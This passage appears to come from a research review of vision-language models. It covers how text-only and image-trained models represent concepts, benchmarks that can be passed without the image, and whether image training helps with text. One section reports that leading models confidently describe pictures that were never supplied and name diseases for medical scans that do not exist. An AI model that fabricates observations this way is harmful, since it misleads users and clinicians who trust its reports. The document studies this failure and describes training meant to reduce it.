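The scores above usually come from a text model that reads a caption once. Wang and colleagues found that a single reading understates what these models can represent. They used the same Wikipedia pairs and neighbour score, but had the model write a 128-token continuation and averaged its representations over that text. When told to imagine seeing a scene, their text-only models became more like an image encoder.

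A language model's representations matched those of the image model DINOv2 more closely when the language model wrote a continuation of the caption, even if the prompt didn't mention the senses. Telling the language model to see raised the match further but lowered its match with an audio encoder, and telling it to hear lowered its match with DINOv2. When the model only read the caption, these instructions lowered the match. Removing words about the senses from the continuations also lowered it. The instructions raised the match more in larger models.

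The simplest explanation is that the model's continuation acts as a more detailed caption. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions bring text models' representations closer to those of image models, and a continuation about fried rice and shrimp has more visual detail than the name of a dish. If this is right, the experiment supports step 2, because the model must have learned those details from text. It gives less support to step 3, because the text model's representation becomes more like the image model's only after the model has written the details out.

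### Whether the kind of data matters less

Step 4 implies that a model could easily connect words with pictures, because its representations of both would already have the same structure. A projector that learned the connection for some concepts should then extend it to others. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by training a LLaVA-1.5 model after removing a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from its captioned pictures. The language model had already learned the words for these concepts, and the image encoder had learned to classify pictures of them, but nothing in the paired training connected the two.

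The resulting model named the missing concepts in 21.5% of pictures that showed them, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on the full data. It described a woman with an umbrella as holding a colourful kite. Two smaller systems, with about 210 million parameters, almost never recognised the missing concepts.

The rotation carried "elephant" into Qwen3-VL without being fitted on that word, but Qwen3-VL had already learned from captioned pictures, whereas the image encoder here had never learned from captions. The projector may also explain part of the failure, because it can fit the concepts in its training data in ways that don't extend to others. The result is strong evidence that sharing broad categories doesn't remove the need for captioned pictures, at least with the usual way of joining the two models. The larger model's 21.5% suggests that some of the connection carries over to new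 concepts, but a developer who left umbrellas out of the captioned pictures would still get a model that usually fails to name them.

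## What knowledge from text contributes to models that see

If the captioned pictures still cover crows and parrots, leaving out a broader word such as "bird" does much less harm than leaving out "umbrella", because the language model has already learned from text that crows and parrots are birds. But knowledge from text can also cause errors, as when a model gives the usual answer about an unusual picture.

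### Categories carried from words to pictures

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, connected DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, to Qwen3 language models. They trained only the projector between the two, so the language model couldn't learn anything new about categories. The training questions were about 1,216 specific kinds of thing, such as "Is there a koala in this image?", and never about the 53 broader categories. They then tested the model on new photographs with questions about the broader categories, such as "Is there an animal in this image?"

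The answers were scored with macro F1, which averages one score for "yes" answers and another for "no" answers, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. For mammals, 332 of the 481 test questions had the answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would be right 69% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 41 out of 100.

The largest model, with eight billion parameters, scored 78.4 on the broader categories, although its training had never linked the names of those categories to pictures. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 39.2. Smaller models also beat this baseline, but not when the researchers replaced what the language model had learned with random numbers. The knowledge that koalas are animals must therefore have come from text.

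A model could get this result by following a rule that whatever is a crow is a bird. To test for this, the researchers attached the wrong names to the training pictures. A model that followed the rule would do equally well with any names:

| Names attached to the training pictures | Score on broader categories |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 78.4 |
| Swapped within a category, such as "crow" for penguins | 79.8 |
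| Swapped across categories, such as "crow" for kayaks | 50.0 |

The transfer therefore depends on the members of a category looking alike to the image encoder. Perhaps the projector learns to send everything that looks like a bird to one region of the language model's vectors, where "crow", "parrot" and "bird" are already close together. That would be simpler than inferring that a crow is a bird. Two other results fit this explanation. Categories whose pictures were more alike transferred better, whereas the language model's score on written questions about a category had no measurable effect on transfer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers also swapped whole categories, for example by giving the names of birds to pictures of school supplies. The score fell only from 57.5 to 51.5, which could be due to chance.

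The "no" questions used incorrect categories picked at random, so many were easy to reject, as in Qin and colleagues' questions about cats. Categories may also be an easy case. Xu and colleagues tried to test whether a model that had learned "below" from pictures could work out "above", but their models never learned the spatial task well enough.

### Which kinds of text help

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, studied which kinds of text make a language model better at vision later. They trained language models from scratch on text they chose, mostly with three billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. They then gave every model the same image encoder and training on pictures, and tested it on 16 public benchmarks.

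Sixteen of the models were each trained on text from a single source, such as law, food writing or code. The one trained on general web pages did best at recognising everyday scenes and at reading text and charts in pictures. Those trained on code, mathematics, academic papers, art or food writing did best at counting, spatial questions and visual puzzles. The result for code is surprising because a language model the researchers used to sort the passages classed only 3.7% of those from code as describing anything visible, compared with 27% of those from web pages.

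The researchers then varied the mixture while keeping the total amount of text fixed. Visual skill kept improving until reasoning text (code, mathematics and science) made up 75% of the mixture. Some description of the visible world was essential, but a small amount was enough. With reasoning text at 60%, raising the share of visual description from 5% to 15% increased average accuracy from 31.9% to 32.7%. Raising it further to 30% lowered accuracy to 31.6%.

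A modest amount of description may already teach a model the words for things, colours and shapes, so that more of it mostly repeats what the model has learned. But because the total is fixed, more description also leaves less room for everything else, so the result is about the proportion of description in the mix. The differences are about one percentage point and come from a single random seed.

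Recognition depended more on the image training. When Han and colleagues tried two other image encoders, more reasoning text still improved results on the reasoning tasks in much the same way, but its effect on recognition varied with the encoder. Removing perception questions from the image training hurt recognition and reading the most.

They checked their recipe by training two models with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One learned from a mixture that suited language tasks. For the other, they replaced most of the literature and some of the web pages with code and mathematics, which cut visual description from about 22% of the text to 15%. The scores are percentages:

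| | Everyday scenes | Science and mathematics | Reading text and charts | Counting, space and puzzles | All 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture for language | 46.9 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 37.3 |
| More code and mathematics | 49.6 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 46.6 | 38.6 |

The second model did better overall, with its largest gains on everyday scenes and reading. It gained only 0.3 points on counting, spatial questions and puzzles, where, based on the smaller experiments, reasoning text should have helped clearly. It was also better at predicting ordinary text, so it may just have been a better language model. The choice of text seems to affect vision, but this check gives little support to the idea that reasoning learned from text carries over to pictures.

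Han and colleagues' evidence from the models' explanations is also modest. They varied the share of code reasoning in the text from 0% to 100% and had another language model judge the resulting models' explanations of their answers about pictures. The share judged sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%.

### How much of an answer comes from each source

A model may answer a question about a picture from the words alone, and its accuracy doesn't show whether it used the picture. Xiu and colleagues therefore used four sets of multiple-choice questions to estimate the redundant, unique and synergistic information behind the answers of 26 vision-language models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters.

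The estimate requires each model's answers with one input missing. To block the picture, the researchers replaced all its vectors with random numbers that had the same average and spread in every dimension, so the model received input of a normal size and scale but without any content. They blocked the text in the same way. The estimate doesn't use the correct answers, so it describes what a model's answer depends on, whether or not the answer is right.

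Information unique to the picture was consistently small, and so was redundant information. What remained divided the tests into two pairs. On MMBench and POPE, models relied heavily on combining picture and text. On Reefknot and PMC-VQA, they relied less on combination and more on information unique to the text. The table shows how closely synergy tracked two other measures across the 26 models, as rank correlations:

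| Test | Subject | Synergy and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | General questions about pictures | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the picture | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | How two objects are related | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | Medical images | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Models that combined more information from the picture and the text were usually more accurate on the first two tests, and they lost more accuracy when the picture was removed. On the medical test, models that drew more information from text alone also tended to be more accurate (0.41), as one would expect if reading a scan takes medical knowledge.

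The small amount of information unique to the picture is weaker evidence than it seems, because Xiu and colleagues tested the picture with all of the text blocked, including the question and the answer options. No picture can show whether the right answer is A or C when the options are hidden. In one of their examples, all four models gave each letter a probability of 0.25 from the picture alone. Anything such a picture contributes then counts as synergy, as with the photograph of the lidded cups.

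Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, found broadly the same patterns in 20 models on six benchmarks, but they used much the same method. Their main experiment avoided that method's problem by keeping the question readable while blocking only the video or only the sound in three models that accept both. Even on questions about music videos that were meant to require both, most of the information was unique to one of them, usually the video.

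Information unique to the text can also be wrong. One MMBench question shows a map of Massachusetts and asks which state it is. From the text alone, Gemma 3 strongly favoured Vermont, but it answered correctly when given the map. The method still counts the mistaken preference as information from text, because it measures influence on the answer.

#### When models learn to combine

Xiu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 and measured it at four points in each of the two training stages. Synergy stayed low while only the projector was learning, then rose during visual instruction tuning, which trains the model on questions about images. Information unique to the text also rose. The 7-billion-parameter version gained more synergy, and the 13-billion-parameter version gained more information unique to the text.

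The two stages differ in both the parts of the model they train and the data they use, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The bird experiment suggests that the questions matter a good deal. The language model stayed frozen throughout that experiment, but training the projector on questions was enough for the whole model to answer new questions about pictures.

All of these estimates need a fixed list of possible answers, so they leave out open-ended tasks such as describing a scene, where the picture should supply most of the information. Multiple-choice options also give a model hints that an open-ended question doesn't. If only one of four options is plausible, the model may not need the picture.

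### When expectations from text override the picture

A language prior is an expectation learned from text that can decide a model's answer about an image. It is useful when the image is unclear. To take an example with invented numbers, if text makes three stripes on an Adidas logo 1,000 times as likely as four, and a blurred photograph favours four by 50 to 1, the combined odds are 20 to 1 for three, so three is the sensible answer. A sharp photograph of four stripes should favour four by far more than 1,000 to 1. If a model still answers three, it is either getting poor information from its image encoder or giving that information too little weight.

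*Vision Language Models are Biased* tested leading models of the time on altered versions of familiar things, including animals, game boards and a logo like Adidas's with a fourth stripe. On average, the models counted correctly only 17.05% of the time. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, apparently because the surroundings had prompted the usual answer, though a plain background may also make counting easier. Accuracy rose to about 40% as the models reasoned for longer, then fell with even more reasoning.

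Xu and colleagues mention a similar mistake, in which a model reports four legs on a three-legged dog. They attribute it to general statements about kinds, such as "lions have manes", which are common in text. Writers mention unusual things disproportionately often, but a sentence about one three-legged dog doesn't change what text conveys about dogs in general.

Vision-language models can fail at visual tasks even when their image encoders capture the information needed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with their own image encoders on tasks such as judging depth, and the complete models did worse. The rest of the model must therefore have lost the encoder's information or failed to use it.

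#### Why training allows this

Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability, whatever the answer is based on. If the words of a question already give the right answer a probability of 0.95, the penalty is only 0.05, and using the picture can't reduce it by more than that. If the words give it a probability of 0.25, using the picture can reduce the penalty by up to 1.39. Training on many questions of the first kind therefore does little to teach a model to use pictures.

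Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, measured this saving in LLaVA-1.5's training data:

gain = penalty without the picture − penalty with the picture

A blurred image stood in for the missing picture. For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", the gain was 0.92 with the right photograph, 0.41 with a cat of another colour and −0.52 with a dog. A negative gain means the picture made the answer less probable.

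The gain can also be calculated for single words. In the examples, it was 6.08 for "black", so the picture made the word about 440 times as probable. Words for posture, such as "lying" (5.99) and "standing" (5.10), also gained a lot, while "the" and "of" gained almost nothing. Without the picture, a reader can guess where "the" belongs in a sentence about a cat, but not whether the cat is lying down.

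Some of the training questions could be answered from common sense. When Lee and Hwang trained only on the examples and words with the largest gains, the model relied less on text and did better than when trained on all the data. This supports their view that the training data cause part of the problem and suggests a fairly easy remedy.

### Benchmarks that models can pass without the picture

Questions that give away their answers are also a problem in tests. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures and videos from six widely used benchmarks and put the questions to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy with the images. The share varied from 60% to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

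These shares include correct guesses. A model that scores 80% on questions with four options would keep 31% of that score by guessing at random. But shares of 70–80% are far more than guessing would explain, so most of a high score on these benchmarks can come from text. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep more or less of their accuracy.

A model can score well on a medical imaging benchmark using text alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without any X-rays. On held-out test questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned which answers tend to go with which questions in that benchmark, not how to diagnose patients, and a hospital's patients won't follow the same patterns.

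Models seldom point out that a picture is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models questions in 20 subject areas about pictures that the researchers had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described details of these pictures more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers often use in evaluations, most models did so 90–100% of the time. When asked to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. Text about scans is mostly about illness, so this may be another effect of writers reporting the unusual.

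When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. Developers often look for faulty questions by asking a model to guess, so they probably miss some that a model can answer without the image when it acts as though it had one.

Han and colleagues raised their models' scores in a similar way. Before the usual training on image questions, they trained the models on the same kind of questions without the images. Average accuracy rose by about 0.9 points. Accuracy rose by about two points on questions that depend on knowledge, but fell slightly on reading text and charts. They advise against making this method standard because it encourages models to answer when no image is present. The improvement also complicates their main result, since some of the visual skill they traced to text may be an ability to answer without using the image.

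#### Whether people need the picture

A model that answers a question without the picture may have memorised the test or recognised its style, so its success doesn't prove that the question is badly written. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore tested people in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*. They took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, all of which people could answer when they had the picture, question and options. Five people then answered each one after seeing only the picture and options, and another five after seeing only the question and options.

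Some questions could be answered from either the image or prior knowledge. One asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map that highlights the state. People who knew the capital didn't need the map, and people who saw only the map could match the state to Cheyenne in the list of options. Another asks which object has a green blanket on its back, and the options are a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building.

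The researchers sorted the questions by whether people could answer them from the picture alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. A simple comparison of models' results with and without each input gave the same label as people in 41.5% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers' method, which adds an estimate of the information in each question, reached 61.3%. People agreed only moderately about which questions they could answer from one source. Deleting every question that some model can answer without the picture would therefore be a crude way to repair a benchmark.

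Developers can also train models to decline when the evidence is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that pairs each question with the right picture, a blank one and two wrong ones, and teaches the model to answer only when the picture is right. Across ten base models, the share of unfounded answers to blank or wrong pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models stopped giving unfounded answers about blank pictures, but still gave them for some wrong pictures of the right kind, such as a scan other than the one the question is about. They also sometimes declined when the picture was right.

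## What training on images changes in a model's handling of text

Training on images might also change how a model answers text-only questions. A model trained on thousands of photographs of kitchens could be better at following a written description of a kitchen. But the extra training could do harm by overwriting some of what the model had learned from text.

Only a comparison of matched models can show how training on images changes a model's handling of text, because other pairs, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, usually differ in size and training text as well. Even matched models differ in the captions, questions and answers that came with the pictures, so if the image-trained model scores better, the added text may be the reason. If it scores no better, the images can't have helped much.

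Early results were mixed. Qin and colleagues cite FLAVA, a vision-language model that scored about eight points higher than its text-only base model on a set of language tests, and Molmo, which scored lower than its text-only base model on MMLU. Overall, they found more reports of harm than of benefit.

### Category knowledge in written scenes

Qin and colleagues took their written scenes from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. GQA lists the objects in each photograph and their attributes, and a program turned these lists into sentences, such as one about a dog on a yellow surfboard. Qin and colleagues then replaced "dog" with "canine", "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal" in turn, adding four questions about absent things each time. The resulting test, TaxonomiGQA, has 148,020 questions about 1,342 scenes.

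A model earned credit for a set only if it answered all five questions correctly, as with the researchers' direct questions about categories. For one score, they counted the questions about broader categories only where the model had already answered the original question about dogs correctly, so a low score can't come from misreading the description.

Six of the seven image-trained models did better than their text-only originals. The exception, LLaVA-1.5, did no better than Vicuna even though its developers had trained it on GQA. Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, which gained the most, were not trained on GQA.

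Image training could have changed the models' knowledge of categories, or only how well they used it. Qin and colleagues found little sign that the knowledge itself changed. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well on the direct questions, a set called TAXOMPS. The two models in each pair also arranged concepts in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, and agreed about equally well with WordNet (0.38 to 0.43, never more than 0.01 apart within a pair).

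They did find differences in how the two Qwen2.5 models processed the questions. For each scene, they measured how much closer the model's vector for "dog" in the description was to "mammal" in the question than to wrong categories such as "fruit". At most layers of the image-trained model, a larger gap went with a higher chance of a right answer. In the text-only model this correlation was weaker, and at some layers it was reversed. Questions that named a true category were also easier to separate from the others in the image-trained model's representations.

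Qin and colleagues conclude that image training helped the models use their category knowledge without fundamentally changing it. The evidence that the knowledge stayed the same is fairly strong, since three kinds of test agree. The evidence that image training helped the models use it is weaker. It consists of correlations in one pair of models, and the link between vectors and answers shrank substantially when the researchers compared "mammal" with the average wrong category instead of the closest one.

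#### Whether the pictures deserve the credit

If pictures caused the improvement, they should help most with categories whose members look alike. Horses look like other equines, but fish and mammals don't look much alike, though both are vertebrates. Qin and colleagues measured these similarities with Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder, on a separate set of photographs. The more a thing looked like the rest of its category, the more often Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly about that category (slope 0.52, standard error 0.19).

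The text-only model's slope was 0.23, with a standard error of 0.17, so it could be due to chance. But the two slopes are only a little more than one standard error apart, so the data don't establish that appearance affects the image-trained model more. Practice could also explain the gain, since vision-language models train on many questions about scenes and TaxonomiGQA contains the same kind of question in text.

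### Questions about the senses

If images teach a model about the physical world, the benefit should show up in questions about how things look. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, put this to the test with 30 models and more than 1,700 items. In PerceptualQA, the larger of their two tests, 1,000 multiple-choice questions concern vision and 400 concern hearing, touch, taste and smell. One asks whether frying or steaming fish is louder. Four pairs of models are matched (the scores are percentages, and guessing would give 25):

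| | Vision, text-only | Vision, image-trained | Other senses, text-only | Other senses, image-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 32.6 | 35.3 | 52.4 | 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 31.4 | 35.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.9 | 41.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B and Qwen2-VL-72B | 52.8 | 54.5 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| People | 85.2 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The image-trained models gained 2.3 points on average over all the questions, which Yang and colleagues consider no clear advantage. Most of the gains on vision are small enough to be due to chance, although all four go in the same direction. Among the closed models, Alibaba's text-only Qwen-Max scored 68.7% overall and its image-trained Qwen-VL-Max scored 64.7%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.0%.

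Every model did worse on vision than on the other senses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60.0% on vision and 91.6% on the others. But much of the visual part tests spatial reasoning rather than how things look, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a turn of 45 degrees, or whether a person's elbows are above their hips when their hands are behind their back. The models did better on questions about colour. Ordinary image training may not cover the spatial questions, since a photograph of a 7 doesn't show it turning.

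The prompt format may have made the spatial questions harder. The example in the prompt gave the answer before the explanation, so a model that followed it had to answer before working through a rotation. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Further training without any pictures, on 1,120 of the questions, raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the remaining 280 from 58.2% to 79.3%. Part of this gain probably came from learning the test's conventions. On questions about shades of colour, the model's score rose to 100%, compared with 66% for people.

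In their other test, SensoryVec, Yang and colleagues checked whether a model's vector for a word such as "small" is closer to "little" than to "big". Image-trained models again did no better than the models they were built from, and BERT had the highest score, 72.2%. The test is hard because models that learn from context tend to give opposites similar vectors. Many of the errors involved similarly spelled words, such as "unwrinkled" and "wrinkled".

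### Shapes described as coordinates

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, looked for a problem that is easy as a picture and hard as text. They generated short Python programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums as separate lines, and shuffled the lines. The model has to say how many of each shape there are, either from the finished picture or from the code. One program includes these four lines, scattered among others:

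- (88, 0) to (88, 90)
- (88, 90) to (0, 90)
- (0, 90) to (0, 0)
- (0, 0) to (88, 0)

To solve this from the code, a model has to find lines that share endpoints, follow them until they form a closed shape, and check the corners, while anyone who sees the picture can tell the answer at once. At (88, 0) the two sides run in the directions (−88, 0) and (0, 90). Their dot product is zero, so the corner is a right angle. Elsewhere in the same program, two sides meet at (115.5, 190) and run in the directions (−50, 0) and (21.5, 57). Their dot product is −1,075, so that shape is not a rectangle.

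Singh and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo with the versions of them trained on images, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. The image-trained models did well when given the picture, but they did about as badly as the text-only originals when given the code, whether or not the prompt included worked examples or let them reason first. LLaVA got only 6% right even with the picture, so the researchers left it out of the rest of the study. The largest Qwen model could often find the total number of shapes by following closed loops step by step, so the main difficulty was telling rectangles from trapeziums.

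The models' representations gave the same result. Probes could partly recover the number of rectangles from the vectors a model computed for the code, but about equally well for both models in a pair. The image-trained models' vectors were also no easier to match with the vectors that DINOv2 gave to the finished pictures.

Singh and colleagues call a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about pictures, and strongly multimodal if training on pictures also improves how it represents text. By this definition, both image-trained models were only weakly multimodal on this task.

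#### Training a model to predict what it would have seen

One explanation is that text had already taught the models as much about shapes as a language model can use. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained a model directly to represent the code as it would represent the picture:

1. They made two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. One copy, the teacher, receives the picture and never changes. The other, the student, has no image encoder and receives only the code.
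2. Each input ends with the marker that opens the model's reply. At that point, each copy has a vector at every layer that reflects what it has just processed.
3. Training adjusts the student to make its vectors more like the teacher's.

If s and t are the student's and teacher's vectors at one layer, each scaled to length 1, the penalty is proportional to

the average over all layers of |s − t|².

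Neither copy received a question or the correct counts. The student could learn only whatever the teacher's vectors recorded about each picture.

Afterwards, the student usually did better on the code than both the original image-trained model and its text-only counterpart. It had trained on programs with at most four shapes, but the gains extended to programs with up to eight. The gains were large without worked examples in the prompt and modest with them. The training slightly reduced the model's scores on common-sense questions (from 60.3% to 59.1%) and on MMLU (from 72.5% to 70.1%).

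This is good evidence that the model still had something useful to learn after training on text, and that the usual image training doesn't provide all the possible benefit. It is weaker evidence that the student learned to visualise, because the training programs came from the same generator as the test. The student may have learned only to read this kind of code. Comparing it with a student trained on the same code and written counts would help distinguish the two explanations.

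### When there is little text

All these models had trained on enormous amounts of text before they received any images. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) instead trained small language models from scratch on between 4,300 and 2.1 million captioned pictures. The largest set contained about 32 million words. Some models learned from the captions alone and some from pictures with full captions. Others learned from pictures labelled with one word of the caption at a time, so they had no information about which words occur together.

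With small datasets, the models trained on pictures and single words were better than the caption-only models at judging which words are related and at predicting features, such as elephants being large. With the largest dataset, the caption-only models did as well or better. The picture-and-word models were also worse at recognising relations such as opposites and at telling nouns from verbs.

The models trained with images did better mostly on concrete words. On pairs of verbs they did clearly worse than the caption-only models, probably because a still picture shows little of an action. They also judged colour words differently from people. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people treat "red" and "blue" as related because both are colours, while these models relied too much on how different the colours look.

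Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the methods they tried couldn't combine full captions and pictures well. One kind of model trained on both learned almost the same word similarities as the caption-only model, which suggests that it got them from the text and made little use of the pictures. Another kind did worse with full captions than with single words.

An older method shows a benefit more consistently. *Language with Vision* (2022) trained GloVe vectors on two small text collections and found that linking the vectors to pictures improved their scores on word-similarity tests.

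Young children also learn words from little language and a lot of visual experience. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on video from a camera that one child had worn at intervals before and around the age of two, together with the speech in the recordings. The network learned to match a number of common words to pictures of what they named. This shows that one child's experience contains enough links between words and sights to teach some word meanings. The study doesn't show that pictures improve a model's handling of text, because its test required choosing a picture, which a text-only model can't do.

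### Competition between text and images

A model that learns from text and images together has to use one set of parameters for both. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 250 experiments on when this helps, using models trained on text, images, speech, code and other kinds of data, singly and in pairs. The paper defines two kinds of data as competing if one model trained on both does worse than two separate models trained on the same amount of each, and as having synergy if the joint model does better.

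Their formula for the joint model's penalty starts from the average of the two separate models' penalties:

joint penalty = average of separate penalties − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the total number of training tokens. C is the maximum benefit the two kinds of data can give each other, and the last two terms are the penalty for sharing. There is synergy when C exceeds this penalty. For example, using invented numbers, if C is 0.2 and the penalty for a small model is 0.5, the joint model is 0.3 worse than separate ones. If a larger model with more data reduces the penalty to 0.1, the joint model is 0.1 better.

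For speech and text, the formula predicted that a joint model would begin to outperform separate models at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a joint model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than the separate models. This result supports the formula, but it is limited evidence about text. The score averages both kinds of data, so performance may have improved more on speech than on text. They also didn't run a similar test at that size for images.

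*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that simple tasks in one kind of data tend to help with the other, whereas complex tasks compete for capacity. Competition was weaker when text and images shared attention layers, which combine information across tokens, but had separate feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that adding visual data hardly changed a model's performance on text, while adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved the images the model generated.

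#### What only pairs can teach

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* that earlier formulas leave out how many pictures come paired with words. In one of their experiments, a network received four written digits as images and four spoken digits as sound, and had to produce four digits. The first answer depended only on the images and the second only on the sound (unique information). For the third, the image and the sound gave the same digit (redundant information). The fourth was the last digit of the sum of a written digit and a spoken digit, so it required both (synergistic information).

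Unpaired images and sounds helped with the first three answers, as long as the network also had some pairs to learn from. Only pairs helped with the fourth, and only after the network had trained on at least about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. Ma and Narayanan therefore gave each kind of information its own term in the formula. When they used experiments with fewer pairs to predict results for fully paired data, the best version of their formula was off by 3.2% on average, compared with 10.4% for the best extension of an earlier formula.

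Their networks learned to classify labelled examples, so the numbers may not apply to language models. The distinction still matters for text-only questions, because skill at combining a picture with words doesn't directly help when there is no picture. Training on images can improve a model's answers to these questions only by teaching it something it can later use when given words alone.

### The same text with and without pictures

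In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together from the beginning. They kept the text fixed at 250 billion tokens and added different amounts of images with accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks stayed about level, and the models became better at spatial questions asked entirely in words.

When a model was trained on ordinary text plus data containing both images and words, and the added data came to 30% of the amount of text, the model needed about 17% more computation than a text-only model to predict ordinary text equally well. That is less than the 30% more computation needed to process the added data, so the added data partly substituted for ordinary text. The experiment can't show whether the images, the words or both helped.

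In October, the same team separated the two in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained two versions of each model on identical text in the same order. One version received the images, and the other received blank padding of the same length in their place. Any difference between the versions must come from the images or from chance. Comparisons between matched models lack this control.

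The two versions performed almost identically on ordinary text. Their prediction losses differed by between −0.1% and +0.13%, and their average scores on 15 language benchmarks were very close. So if the added data helped the earlier models predict ordinary text, the improvement probably came from its words rather than its images. On text that accompanied images, the version trained with pictures did better, as expected, and its relative advantage became about 1.8 times as large with each tenfold increase in training computation.

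Training on images helped with some questions asked only in words. At the largest size trained, the version with images stayed ahead of the text-only version at working out where things are, finding a route and planning a series of moves, all of which involve keeping track of an arrangement of objects or updating it step by step. Its lead was less consistent on geometry, physical common sense and simple spatial relations. The experiment covers models with up to three billion active parameters, and Wu and colleagues caution that their fitted trends don't show whether runs with other random seeds would agree.

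These gains seem to conflict with the results on shapes, where training on images brought no improvement. The amount of text may explain part of the difference. Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo had finished their text training before their developers added images. The models that gained learned from both at once, and from a quarter of the text that Han and colleagues gave their two largest models. Zhuang and colleagues had found that images help less as the amount of text grows, so a lead in finding routes might also shrink in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

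The questions also differ in how precise the spatial knowledge must be. Following a route described in words requires a rough sense of layout, which many photographs show. Telling a rectangle from a trapezium by its coordinates requires exact angles, and captions and questions about photographs give a model little reason to learn to work those out from numbers. Images seem most likely to help with text when the model has had relatively little text, when the question depends on the appearance or arrangement of concrete things, and when training rewards the model for connecting words with how things look. Ordinary training on questions about pictures mostly rewards that connection only while a picture is present, which may be why Singh and colleagues' student improved where ordinary image training had not helped.
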